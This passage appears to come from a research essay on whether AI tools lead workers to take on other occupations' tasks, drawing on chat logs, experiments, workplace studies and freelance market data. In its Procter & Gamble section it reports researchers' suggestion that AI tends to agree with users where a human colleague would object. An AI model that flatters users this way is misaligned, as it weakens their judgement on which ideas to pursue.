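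To reduce this problem, the researchers looked at each worker's other tasks. A worker has more reason to learn AI if most people use it for her other tasks, whatever she thinks of the technology. They used this difference to estimate that a ten-point increase in the share of a worker's other tasks done with AI makes her 5.4 to 7.0 points more likely to use it for the remaining one. The estimate assumes that enthusiasts don't choose jobs full of tasks that suit AI. The researchers could control only for broad occupational groups, because task lists within a detailed occupation are too similar to compare this way.

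If they are right, crossover could plausibly happen when, for example, a marketing manager gets used to ChatGPT while writing promotional copy and then tries it on a broken form. The survey cannot show whether she does this, because it lists only activities from each respondent's own occupation. The researchers could add a few random activities from other occupations and ask anyone who selected one whether they had done it before using AI. They could also survey the same people a year later to see whether the new duties had lasted.

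### What mislabelled messages do to the crossover share

Bick and colleagues also compared their survey with three sets of chat logs and found that the mix of tasks people use AI for differed between sources. The correlation between the survey's task shares and those in the logs was 0.34 for Anthropic's Claude, 0.11 for ChatGPT and 0.10 for Microsoft's Copilot, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The logs also correlated weakly with one another, at no more than 0.38.

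Editing alone accounts for half of the disagreement with the ChatGPT data, measured by squared differences. It makes up 15.1 percent of ChatGPT messages, but only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations whose official lists include it. Many other people edit, but O*NET treats their editing as part of a larger task, such as preparing a report or drafting a legal document.

Bick and colleagues give the example of an economics professor who asks AI to help analyse data for a research project. In O*NET's terms, she is researching a topic in her field. A model given only her message may label it as analysing data to find trends, a task O*NET does not list for her occupation. Similarly, if a marketer analyses last month's sales for a campaign report, her own work could be labelled as finance.

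Chin and Richmond knew each user's department, but the procedure they describe does not use it to label messages. Treating editing as generic avoided the biggest problem, as Bick and colleagues acknowledge. But other generic messages may still be specialist work, and some cross-occupation messages may be the user's own work under a more basic name. The table starts from Chin and Richmond's July shares and shows how they would change if a hypothetical number of messages were mislabeled.

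| Assumed error, per 100 messages | Crossover, all messages | Crossover, without generic messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8% | 43.5% |
| 10 generic messages were really the user's own work | 16.8% | 34.6% |
| 10 generic messages were really another occupation's work | 26.8% | 55.1% |
| 4 cross-occupation messages were really the user's own work | 12.8% | 33.2% |
| 10 generic and 4 cross-occupation messages were really the user's own work | 12.8% | 26.3% |

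The survey paper's argument points to the errors that lower crossover, because most of the work labelled basic there, such as a lawyer editing a contract, is part of the person's own occupation.

The survey is an imperfect standard for judging chat logs. The activity with the most AI use in it is directing organisational operations, activities or procedures, which could describe almost anything a manager does. The survey also counts each task once per worker, while the ChatGPT data give more weight to tasks that take many messages, so the two would differ even if every task were labelled correctly.

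Merging the 332 activities into 37 broader ones raises the survey's correlation with ChatGPT from 0.11 to 0.54. Much of the disagreement is therefore about fine distinctions between similar activities. Those distinctions still matter for a measure of crossover, which can depend on whether a message is about analysing a campaign or analysing data.

### Spread across tasks and across occupations

The studies use words such as "breadth" and "adoption" for quite different measurements.

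| Study | What the researchers counted | How they knew the occupation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chin and Richmond | ChatGPT messages about specialist work | Users' sign-up details | 43.5% outside the user's occupation |
| Yang and colleagues | Perplexity queries | Inferred | 50% outside it for Search, 59% for Computer |
| Iscenko and colleagues | O*NET tasks with at least 25 Gemini users | Inferred from conversations | 21% of tasks in the median occupation with any |
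| Johnston and colleagues | Weekly Codex users | Not used for this result | 26.6% used a skill |
| Bick and colleagues | US workers | Asked in a survey | 45% used generative AI for their job |

Records that track use over time show that AI is spreading. More workers use it, ChatGPT messages are less concentrated in a few activities, and Codex is growing fastest outside software development. All of this could happen without anyone taking on another occupation's work. If every worker in an office began using AI for two more of their existing duties, the survey would show higher adoption, Google would probably count more tasks, and OpenAI would see a wider mix of messages.

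Of the results here from outside OpenAI, only Perplexity's is directly about workers crossing into other occupations' tasks, and it depends on inferred occupations. The other studies make it more plausible that a marketer would try ChatGPT on an unfamiliar task, but they don't show how often this happens or whether the tasks people bring to ChatGPT are new to them.

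## What experiments and workplace studies show about unfamiliar work

Usage records can show that the furniture shop's marketing manager repairs her order form with ChatGPT every month, but not whether the repairs keep working or how long the developer spends checking them. Experiments are better suited to measuring the quality of the work, because researchers can give everyone the same unfamiliar task, decide at random who gets AI, and have experts grade the results. To find out how the work affects colleagues, somebody has to spend time in a workplace and observe them.

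### How close outsiders come to specialists

Web analysts at IG Group, a British online trading company, write the articles about investing on its website. In 2024, researchers from Harvard and Stanford had other employees try writing them, and randomly chose who would get help from an AI tool built for the purpose. Their paper, *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025), examines when AI lets people from one occupation do another occupation's core work equally well and equally fast.

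The 78 participants were 12 web analysts, 26 marketing specialists, who do related work but don't usually write such articles, and 40 technology specialists such as software developers, according to Rand (2026), in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*. They first planned an article and then wrote it. The researchers graded the articles for clarity and competence, using a scoring chart from IG's head of research. The average grades with AI, out of 5, were:

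| Group | People in the study | Planning | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 12 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 26 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 40 | 4.05 | 3.42 |

The analysts, marketers and technology specialists planned about equally well. The marketers also wrote almost as well as the analysts, but the technology specialists' articles scored about 13 percent lower. Vendraminelli and colleagues call the point where AI can no longer close the gap a "GenAI wall". They think AI is good at supplying general, structured knowledge, such as what an article should cover, but that turning this into a good article takes some experience of similar work.

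The result for the technology specialists is firmer than the one for the marketers, who were compared with only 12 analysts. If individual grades typically lay about 0.7 points from their group's average, chance could move the gap between marketers and analysts by nearly half a point in either direction. Chance is a less likely explanation for the half-point gap between technology specialists and marketers, but the distance between their occupations may not explain it either. The researchers could assign AI at random but not careers, and people who become software developers may write less well to begin with.

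AI also cut the average time for planning and writing from 150 minutes to 45. If the analysts sped up as much as everyone else, developers with AI were no faster than analysts with AI and wrote worse articles. In that case, the time saved is a good reason to give people the tool, but not to move the work to another department unless the analysts are too busy.

OpenAI counts near and distant crossings alike, but the IG results suggest that a designer who writes an advertisement will do better than a lawyer who repairs a website. Many of the common crossings are near ones, so the quality of the work may be quite good, though these crossings also change a job least. The low repeat rates for legal and financial tasks are also consistent with a wall, but they could be low because workers rarely need to do those tasks.

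### Product ideas at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company. Employees from research and development (R&D) and from the commercial side spent one day in mid-2024 on a real problem from their own business unit, such as an idea for a new product or its packaging. The journal version covers 791 of them. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in a pair with someone from the other side of the company, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Experts who did not know who had used AI graded the proposals from 1 to 10.

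People who worked alone with AI did at least as well as pairs without it. Compared with people who worked alone without AI, pairs without AI scored about 6 percent higher, and both individuals and pairs with AI scored about 10 percent higher.

Without AI, R&D staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones, but with AI this difference practically disappeared. This is the experiment's closest equivalent to the task crossover in OpenAI's study. However, the experts' grades did not depend on how technical a proposal was, so there is no sign that ideas improved by becoming more balanced.

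Dell'Acqua and colleagues also compared employees who regularly develop new products with those who rarely do, and concluded that AI can substitute for the expertise of more experienced colleagues. Their figures support this less well than it seems, because the two groups' average scores were only 0.02 standard deviations apart among people working alone without AI (a standard deviation is the typical spread of the scores). There was hardly any gap for AI to close. AI raised the less experienced group's score by 0.32 standard deviations and the more experienced group's by 0.43. It clearly helped people with little experience of the task, but the experiment can't show what it does for someone who starts far behind.

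The participants also had to produce a proposal rather than a working product. At IG, planning was the stage where AI helped outsiders perform as well as specialists, so the two experiments are more consistent than their headline results make them seem.

At Procter & Gamble, pairs using AI were worse at picking their best idea. Each participant or pair wrote five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose the idea that experts rated highest about 50 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for pairs with AI and 20 percent for a random choice. The AI users still produced better proposals because their ideas were better on average. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that AI tends to agree with people where a human colleague would object. A marketer who uses AI to repair a website alone has no colleague to object, and she may not know enough to spot the problems herself.

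Both experiments date from 2024, and current models are far better at writing and repairing software. A newer model might well narrow the gap at IG. Better drafts would solve much of the problem if the developers' articles were weak because the AI's drafts needed expert editing. But if the developers didn't know what IG's readers wanted, they would still leave that out when instructing a newer model.

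### What people can do without the AI

Neither group of researchers tested the participants again after taking the AI away. Researchers did so in an older trial at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), where consultants who had done data science with ChatGPT answered technical questions no better afterwards. Each consultant attempted two of three tasks, which BCG lists as writing Python code, building a predictive model and checking statistical analyses produced by ChatGPT. The consultants reached 75 to 90 percent of the performance of 44 data scientists who worked without AI, according to Fortune (2024).

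*GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, an early paper on the trial by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, compares the AI to a mechanical suit that makes people stronger only while they wear it. One of the researchers worked at OpenAI, so the company has had evidence for the "borrowing" interpretation from its own staff for about two years.

In the predictive modelling task, however, consultants with ChatGPT were more likely to go wrong than those without it, Management-Issues reports. A separate BCG experiment with 758 knowledge workers, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, similarly found that AI improved performance on some tasks and worsened it on others that seemed equally difficult. People from outside a field are poorly placed to tell in advance whether AI will help or hurt their work on a given task.

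The experiments from 2026 focus more on learning than on the quality of cross-occupation work. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask AI for help. People who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and their scores with AI overestimated how well they would do alone. Those who reasoned more on their own during the AI period improved more.

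People who ask for help may be the ones who were struggling anyway. Wu and colleagues accounted for this by estimating each person's ability at the start, but that is weaker than randomly assigning who gets help. They did vary the cost of a request and found that people asked more often when it was lower. Another question costs office workers with a ChatGPT subscription almost nothing.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran an experiment closer to office work. According to Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*, software engineers completed a task using a code library that was new to them, some with AI and some without. The AI group was slightly faster, but the difference could have been due to chance. In a quiz afterwards, they scored 17 percent lower, with the largest gap on questions about finding and fixing faults. Engineers who asked the AI questions did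 better than those who only had it write the code.

In OpenAI's September results, people asked for fewer explanations when a task lay outside their occupation. If that difference is real, they use ChatGPT in a way that was associated with less learning among Anthropic's engineers. But the engineers who asked questions may have been keener to learn in the first place, and a quiz after one task can't measure what someone learns over six months of repairing the same website.

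Some people do use AI to learn a second field. *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (2026) describes researchers who found AI most helpful where they knew least. One said that it offered little new in her main field, operations management, but was "educating" her in labour economics. Another used it to find out which concepts existed in an unfamiliar field, then searched for them herself. Four in five were highly confident in their main field but only about a quarter in their second, so most were judging AI's help in a field they were less sure of. They could have felt helped without producing good work, as IG's developers may have.

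No existing source of data covers both learning and everyday work on a large scale. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this the "stock–formation gap": usage records show people using AI alongside the skills they already have, while only controlled studies can detect whether they gain new ones. It also notes that outcomes in those studies vary a lot with how people interact with the AI. A worker who keeps returning to the same task over four months could therefore be becoming competent at it or dependent on the AI.

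### Colleagues who join later

Experiments end once experts have graded the work, but in a workplace other people have to deal with the result. Jana Retkowsky, Ella Hafermalz and Marleen Huysman had a year's access to the creative department of RTL Nederland, a Dutch media company, where they observed and interviewed staff. They also analysed 207 images made with AI, along with the prompts and reactions, according to VU Amsterdam's *What is the impact of generative AI on the creative sector?* (2026).

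Before AI, a senior creative would offer the client a few rough concepts, and graphic designers, photographers and others would then help shape the campaign. With the image generator Midjourney, the senior creative can show the client a polished picture at the start. The others then have to carry out the idea in the picture, The Irish Times reports.

The researchers call this "process collapse" because brainstorming, sketching and production merge, and one person does all three. It is fast, and Retkowsky says the creative directors loved being able to visualise their own ideas. But colleagues who used to correct problems early now sometimes see the idea late. Clients also tend to expect the final result to match a finished-looking image. If a designer then notices that the lighting in the image is impossible to reproduce, she has to disappoint the client, when previously she could have corrected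 a sketch.

RTL is the clearest case here of AI making a lasting change to who does what. The senior creative's job has grown to include early creative work that used to be part of other people's jobs. A record of the senior creative's AI use would show the added work, but not that other people had lost it. Retkowsky told the Financial Times, whose column The Irish Times reprinted, that teams that avoid the awkward conversation about this shift could "end up pushing people out", even when nobody intends it.

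The Irish Times reports that Damian Grimshaw of King's College London and his co-authors found a similar overlap at video game companies, where some artists write code and some programmers make artwork. The newspaper describes the study as forthcoming. Grimshaw thinks this overlap between roles deserves as much attention as AI's effect on junior and senior workers.

*Beyond Copy-and-Paste* (Ahmed, 2026) draws on 20 interviews with staff of game studios in the US and Europe. One finance team used to wait two or three days for a remote analytics team to send figures. Its business controller then used ChatGPT to write a script that fetches them at the push of a button. An engineer made 30 icons in a day, a job that would have taken a contractor weeks. A marketing team tested 16 art styles on its audience without commissioning an artist.

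Ahmed found that such efforts worked because people reached into neighbouring fields, where they understood the problem and lacked only the technical skill. Many of the tasks were too minor for the specialists to get round to, so nobody would have done them without AI. That kind of broadening adds work without taking any from colleagues in the firm. The icons are a less comfortable case because a contractor lost the job, and contractors do not appear in a studio's headcount or its ChatGPT records.

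These are the studios' own accounts, and Ahmed chose studios that had already adopted AI to some degree. No independent expert graded the icons, and the engineer needed them only to be "good enough". Only three of the 20 studios had AI workflows across a whole team, and all three were built around AI from the start. In *The Adoption of Generative AI in Video Game Production*, Heslinga, Chiesa and Loots (2025) found that output quality and the difficulty of fitting AI into production limited its use at four other studios.

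### The time other people spend

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied a US technology company with 200 employees for eight months. Ye was regularly on site, attended meetings and conducted more than 40 interviews. She told Laura Counts of Berkeley's Haas business school that people began to do work that someone else would previously have done, or that nobody would have attempted.

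AI made it easy to start things, so employees sent prompts at lunch or in the evening and kept several pieces of work going at once, though the company had not told them to. They described momentum and new abilities while working with AI, but some felt busier and more stretched when they looked back over a longer period. Ye warns that extra effort can quietly become what managers expect.

Specialists took on part of the extra work. Engineers at the company ended up helping co-workers whose AI-built software was incomplete, Scientific American reports. *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026), a study of system administrators, reports that AI raises expectations of how much people should produce, and that those expectations don't account for the time it takes to check the AI's work by hand.

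Checking can decide whether a new task is worth taking on. Suppose the shop's developer needs 60 minutes to repair the order form. The marketing manager can do it in 30 with ChatGPT, and the developer then needs 15 minutes to check the repair. If one repair in five is so bad that the developer has to start again, the average total is:

30 + 15 + 0.2 × 60 = 57 minutes

The shop saves three minutes per repair, and the developer's time falls from 60 minutes to 27. If two repairs in five fail, the total rises to 69 minutes and the shop loses time, although the developer still saves some. Fixing the form sooner may matter more than the minutes saved or lost if it would otherwise stay broken until Monday. The marketing manager's chat history would look much the same in all these cases because it doesn't record the developer's time.

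Ranganathan and Ye had no similar company without AI for comparison, so they can't rule out other causes for the increased workload. Figures from Multitudes, a company that tracks software teams, have the same weakness. The more than 500 developers it assessed merged 27.2 percent more code changes and submitted 19.6 percent more work outside their normal hours, but the figures don't establish that AI caused either change. Multitudes's founder thinks employers' rising expectations contributed, according to Scientific American.

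### Why the experiments look more favourable

Procter & Gamble's employees were more enthusiastic and less frustrated after a day with AI than after a day without it. Ye's interviewees also described excitement in the moment, but they eventually felt stretched. The two results are compatible, because one day is too short for managers to raise their expectations or for a person to accumulate five new responsibilities.

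The evidence on collaboration is harder to reconcile. At Procter & Gamble, an individual with AI matched a pair, which might lead a manager to stop pairing people. But at RTL, something useful was lost when colleagues joined later. In another field experiment, *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, employees who adopted AI formed more ties with one another. The proposed reasons are that AI frees up time for working together and makes its users more useful to consult. These findings may be compatible, since the marketing manager could talk to the developer more often than before and still bring her in only after the form has gone live.

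Perhaps the most important difference is who chooses the task. IG's developers had to write an article whether or not they had any sense of how to write one. The game studio's finance team chose a problem it knew well and could check the answer because it knew roughly what the numbers should be. Workers in OpenAI's data also chose what to bring to ChatGPT, so their work may be better than experiments with assigned tasks suggest, at least where they recognise what they don't know.

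The standard for judging the work also differs. The researchers at IG compared the outsiders' average grades with the specialists', while the engineer's icons only had to be good enough for the game. Both standards are reasonable, and which one applies depends on whether a specialist was available. A firm that reads about the icons and then replaces its art department with engineers has overlooked this difference, because it already had specialists whose work it could compare with the engineers'.

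### Repetition with and without improvement

One of Ahmed's interviews best illustrates OpenAI's hope that repeated tasks will grow into broader jobs. A product manager at a mobile game studio needed answers from messy data tables and used AI to write the database queries. At first, 70 to 80 percent of the queries failed. He kept a document listing the tables' quirks, gave it to the AI with each request, and added to it after every bad result. After several months, about 5 percent failed, and the studio was extending the method to the whole company.

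It helped that he had written queries before, knew the tables, and could usually tell when a result was wrong. He might still have missed a query that ran without errors but counted the wrong players. Even so, each repetition improved the next, and a colleague could use the document to take over from him.

Workers may also repeat an activity because their earlier work was bad. If the marketing manager's repair to the order form fails every few weeks, she will return to ChatGPT every month, and OpenAI's measure will count her as having an established new activity. To tell her apart from the product manager, the shop would have to record how often her repairs fail and how much of the developer's time they take. It could also occasionally ask her to explain a repair before she publishes it.

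## What freelance contracts, job advertisements and job titles show

If the furniture shop's marketing manager has taken over the website, records unrelated to ChatGPT should eventually change too. The shop might stop signing contracts with a developer, or mention the website when it advertises for her successor. Freelance contracts should change first, because clients write a new description of the work for each project, while an employee can keep the same job description for years.

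The third study in the *Work at the Frontier* series, published on 10 November 2026, is about freelance work. OpenAI and Upwork, a large online marketplace for freelancers, compare what people use ChatGPT for with what clients hire freelancers to do, and examine job postings that involve AI. They report that demand is shifting between services, that clients are combining skills in new ways, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours.

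OpenAI and Upwork are also business partners. In April, Upwork (2026) launched an app inside ChatGPT that helps users find freelancers and draft job posts. Both companies benefit if clients believe that AI leads to bigger freelance projects.

### Bigger projects at similar hourly rates

According to Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), AI-related postings had fixed-price budgets about 52 percent higher than other postings, but hourly rates only 1.5 percent higher. Both comparisons adjust for the subcategory of work and the month of posting. Among hourly contracts with any recorded time, AI-related ones involved about 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days. The price and hours data run to April 2026 and leave out the top 1 percent of posted prices.

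An hourly contract with 41 percent more hours at a 1.5 percent higher rate would be worth about 43 percent more, which is not far from the gap in fixed budgets. This is only a rough check because the samples differ, but it suggests that AI-related projects are larger but don't pay much more per hour.

The study describes associations, which could reflect the kind of project that clients label as AI. A client who wants a chatbot connected to a stock system will probably mention AI, while one with a broken order form may not, and both jobs could fall under web development. Suppose small projects in that subcategory cost $400 and large ones $2,000, with or without AI. If half of the AI-related projects and a quarter of the others are large, the average budgets are $1,200 and $800. The AI-related average is 50 percent higher, although AI has not changed the price or size of any project.

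Upwork (2026) had reported a much larger hourly figure in its *Future Workforce Index* in July, when it found that freelancers doing AI work earned 34 percent more per hour than those not using AI in their work. That figure concerns earnings, not posted rates, and the company's announcement mentions no adjustment for the type of work, which could produce a gap of this size by itself. If software work paid $60 an hour and writing $30, with or without AI, and software made up 80 percent of AI work but a third of other work, with writing making up the rest, AI work would pay $54 an hour on average and other work $40, a 35 percent difference.

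The AI label is also unstable. Zhu, Tyson and Hui (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, studied more than 1.8 million posts on another marketplace, Freelancer.com, and found that ChatGPT held a leading position among the AI tools. But Rzeczpospolita's *AI przejmuje proste zlecenia. Freelancer częściej zarabia na wideo i programowaniu* reports that clients on the Polish platform Useme now ask less often for particular AI tools and more often for the ability to use AI on a specific task. If clients come to take AI use for granted and stop mentioning it, a growing share of AI-assisted work will fall into the comparison group.

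### Whether freelance jobs have become broader

OpenAI and Upwork say that the mix of work broadened across AI-related postings. Clients may be asking for AI in more fields, such as translation and bookkeeping, while each job stays as narrow as before. Or a single posting may combine tasks that clients used to give to different people, such as writing a product page, making its video and building it into the website. Only the second would make anyone's job broader, so the study's point about clients combining tasks in new ways is more relevant to OpenAI's argument about jobs than the wider mix is.

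Upwork's *In-Demand Skills 2026* is mostly about the first kind of change. Demand for the fast-growing skills that explicitly mention AI rose by 109 percent in a year, compared with 23 percent for the rest. Upwork says AI work increasingly means using the tools within existing disciplines.

Useme's records come closer to showing a change in duties. The platform analysed almost 125,000 contracts and 12,000 advertisements from the year to September 2026. Rzeczpospolita reports that social media specialists received fewer jobs running profiles and writing posts, and more jobs that involved editing video. Their work has not necessarily broadened, since they lost some tasks as they gained others.

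The median value of a copywriting job on Useme rose by more than 22 percent while the number of contracts fell by 12 percent. Useme's chief executive, Przemysław Głośny, thinks that experienced writers with AI can now take on large projects that used to need several people. That would mean these writers were broadening their work, but the disappearance of cheap jobs could produce the same figures. Removing the cheapest 12 of every 100 contracts moves the median up to what used to be the 56th percentile. If about two-thirds of contract values originally lay between a quarter of the median and four times it, this alone could raise the median by around 23 percent. Rzeczpospolita also mentions a smaller share of the cheapest projects as a possible explanation.

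Freelancers can also change fields without waiting for an employer. A contract in a new field is stronger evidence that a worker has moved into it than a chat message is, because a client agreed to pay for the work. But a translator who moves into video editing because translation jobs have become scarce has changed occupations under pressure, unlike a marketer who adds website repairs to a secure job.

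### Small jobs that clients no longer post

If the shop's developer is a freelancer, each repair the marketing manager makes with ChatGPT could mean one fewer small contract. Upwork's management said in the first quarter of 2026 that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less, according to *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The article's examples include posters, product descriptions and simple website changes, which are also typical of the tasks ChatGPT users take on from other occupations.

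The data company Vollna counted more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025 and found fewer postings in 11 of 12 main categories, Huxiu reports. Writing postings fell by 32 percent, IT and networking by 27 and translation by 20. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3 percent and the whole market by 19.1 percent. Clients may have posted fewer projects overall because they were short of money or had moved to another platform. The steeper fall at entry level is consistent with clients doing simple work themselves, but they could also have hired employees for it or decided they no longer need it.

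A client's accounts would be more informative than a missing posting, since they could show payments to freelancers falling as payments for AI rise. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) looks at business spending in this way. But the accounts would not show whether the marketing manager, the owner or an AI agent did the work.

Clients have also changed how they choose freelancers. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through about 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand in the categories most exposed to AI fell by about 7 percent after ChatGPT's launch. Profiles, education, job history and client ratings together became about 7.8 percent less useful for predicting who got work, while the hourly rate became more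 useful.

UCLA Anderson Review attributes this to AI narrowing the gap between skilled and less experienced workers, so clients see them as more interchangeable. If so, an outsider with AI should find it easier to compete for specialist work. But profiles may also have become less informative because ChatGPT can polish anyone's. That explanation fits client ratings less well, because freelancers don't write them.

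Clients can probably do more of this work with AI now than they could when most of these data ended. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 real Upwork jobs with a median price of $200, and experts judge whether the results are as good as the freelancers'. The best model's success rate rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 15.8 percent in July 2026 and 41.3 percent in November, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* The price comparison in the OpenAI and Upwork study ends in April. AI still often fails at programming jobs, so developers may be safer than people who design posters for shops.

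### How long changes in jobs took to reach the records

Employees' duties are harder to track than freelancers' because employers describe them in writing less often. A 2020 study by Atalay and his co-authors used newspaper job advertisements from 1950 to 2000 and found that much of the change in tasks occurred within job titles. The text of an advertisement can show changes that the job title doesn't show. For example, a firm might advertise for a secretary in both 1960 and 1995 but ask for shorthand in 1960 and spreadsheets in 1995.

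The advertisement data cover half a century, but that doesn't mean any one job took that long to change. An employer may not advertise a job's new duties until the person in it leaves. Suppose a quarter of posts fall vacant each year and employers update every advertisement at once. Only about 9 percent of posts would be advertised within four months, the length of OpenAI's September panel, and 58 percent within three years. Many employers also reuse old advertisements. A lack of new duties in this year's advertisements would therefore be weak evidence that workers' duties have stayed the same.

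Job titles take even longer to reflect new work. Chin and Richmond cite a 2024 study, which Chin co-wrote with Autor, Salomons and Seegmiller, on how technology produces new kinds of work that eventually enter official classifications. The four researchers compared US census lists of job titles over about eight decades and found that most people now work in specialities introduced since 1940. The Census Bureau usually revised these lists every ten years, so a new speciality could be well established before it appeared there.

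The two historical studies also concern different changes. One is a change in the work done under an existing title, as when the marketing manager takes over the website but keeps her title. The other is the emergence of new titles, which may happen if enough firms hire people specifically to supervise AI-built websites. OpenAI's September claim is about the first change, so waiting for new titles would be the wrong way to test it.

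### Why firms might split jobs or combine them

When tasks become cheaper, firms may broaden jobs or, as Gans argues, split them into narrower roles. The outcome depends partly on how much time and effort it takes to hand work from one person to another. Specialists are usually faster, but someone has to explain the task to them and wait for the result.

Suppose a salesperson at the furniture shop photographs a table, and the picture needs retouching. The salesperson would need 40 minutes to do it alone. A designer would need 10 minutes, plus 15 for the two of them to discuss it, so the shop gives the job to the designer. AI then cuts the retouching to 12 minutes for the salesperson and 5 for the designer, but the discussion still takes 15. The salesperson can now finish the picture sooner alone, so the shop makes retouching part of the sales job.

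For the opposite case, suppose two salespeople each measure customers' rooms and then prepare quotes. If one did all the measuring and the other all the quotes, practice would save them 20 minutes per customer. But the second would need 30 minutes to understand the first one's notes, so they don't divide the work. An AI tool that turns the notes into a clear plan cuts those 30 minutes to 5. Splitting the job now saves 15 minutes per customer, so they split it, and each has a narrower role.

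OpenAI's crossover measure would detect only the first of these changes. It would count the salesperson's messages about retouching as design work, a sign that the job may be broadening. The two people who divide up measuring and quoting do nothing new, so a study that looks for work outside people's occupations would miss that their jobs are getting narrower.

In an interview with Edgecliffe-Johnson (2026), *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers*, Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, predicts that companies will keep fewer full-time employees and break jobs into "atomic units of work" for flexible workers. Brown has an interest in this prediction because Upwork earns money when companies hire freelancers. Brown also argues that few businesses want AI to build something as critical as their website without an expert, which would limit how far the marketing manager's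 new role could extend.

### Jobs that OpenAI expects to reorganise

*The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), also from OpenAI, sorts 921 US occupations by asking whether people can use AI extensively in the occupation, whether that would probably reduce the number of workers needed, and whether the work could continue with much less human involvement. Occupations for which the answers are yes, yes and no go in the "reorganize" category, which covers about 24 percent of jobs. The categories resemble forecasts, but OpenAI says they are not forecasts of job losses.

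A person may be essential because the work is physical, depends on a human relationship, or requires someone to be legally accountable. Richmond's example is a lawyer who still has to represent clients but can handle far more of them with AI. Whether the profession then shrinks depends on how much more legal work people buy when it gets cheaper. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the amount people buy divided by the percentage change in price.

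For example, suppose AI cuts the labour needed for each piece of work by 10 percent and the price also falls by 10 percent. With an elasticity of 0.4, ignoring the minus sign, clients buy 4 percent more work, and the total labour needed falls by about 6 percent (0.90 × 1.04 = 0.936). With an elasticity of 1.5, they buy 15 percent more, and the labour needed rises by 3.5 percent. Richmond classes occupations as jobs that grow with AI if they have high AI exposure and demand for their work responds strongly enough to price.

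| Category | Share of jobs | Unemployment, first quarter of 2024 | Unemployment, first quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 18% | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| Will reorganize | 24% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Grow with AI | 12% | 3.5% | 3.8% |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 4.5% | 5.1% |

The July report describes reorganising jobs as those whose daily tasks may shift considerably, and presents the *Work at the Frontier* series as a way to understand that process. But the category is not a good guide to where task crossover happens. Richmond lists graphic designers and software developers among the occupations with the most elastic demand, and says that sales and marketing jobs also tend to have high elasticities. Many of these jobs would therefore probably count as growing rather than reorganising, although designers and marketers often do tasks from other occupations in OpenAI's data.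 The framework also starts from each occupation's existing O*NET tasks, so it can identify duties that AI may take over but not new ones that workers may pick up.

The classification depends heavily on the judgement of OpenAI's own models. GPT-5.4 assessed whether each occupation needs a person, and a model also estimated how demand would respond to lower prices. Richmond warns that these demand estimates are rough and no substitute for good causal evidence. The jobs in the 24 percent are best treated as jobs to watch.

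So far, unemployment has not followed the framework's order. It rose by 0.3 percentage points in each of the three categories with high AI exposure, and by 0.6 points among jobs with less immediate change. These figures give no evidence that AI exposure has increased job losses, but they are weak evidence about duties, because a worker whose job has broadened is still employed.

### Fewer vacancies in exposed occupations

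Job advertisements in Europe look less reassuring. The credit insurer Coface and the Observatory for Threatened and Emerging Jobs compared French occupations within the same sector. By the third quarter of 2026, occupations with ten percentage points more AI exposure had 12.4 percent lower growth in vacancies since ChatGPT's launch, according to IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026). The figures were 10.8 percent for Germany and 10.2 percent for Sweden. In France, the slower growth affected both experienced workers and beginners in sales, accounting, human resources, IT and law, which overlap with OpenAI's eight groups.

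Coface economist Aurélien Duthoit notes that companies may not replace people who leave. If the shop's developer were an employee who left and the marketing manager took over the repairs, the shop would advertise one fewer job and the manager's job would become broader. But the shop would also advertise one fewer job if it had cut back on its website or given the repairs to an AI agent. The researchers say they cannot isolate AI's contribution to the shortfall, and they count vacancies without measuring which duties the remaining advertisements contain.

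Studies from different countries also disagree about when the decline began. In the French data, exposure and vacancies had no statistically significant relationship before ChatGPT. But in the United States, a team led by Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh found that unemployment risk in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before the launch, and levelled off afterwards. The Decoder's *New study disrupts the narrative that ChatGPT's launch triggered a job decline* lists higher interest rates and a correction after pandemic hiring among the possible causes. Both results may be right, since vacancies and unemployment can move at different times, but Frank's finding means it is risky to simply compare the years before and after ChatGPT.

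To find out whether jobs have broadened, researchers would need to read job advertisements as well as count them. They could compare what the same employer asked for under the same title in 2022 and 2026. If the later advertisement for a marketing manager added maintaining the website, for example, they would need to ask the employer whether that duty was new or just missing from the earlier advertisement.
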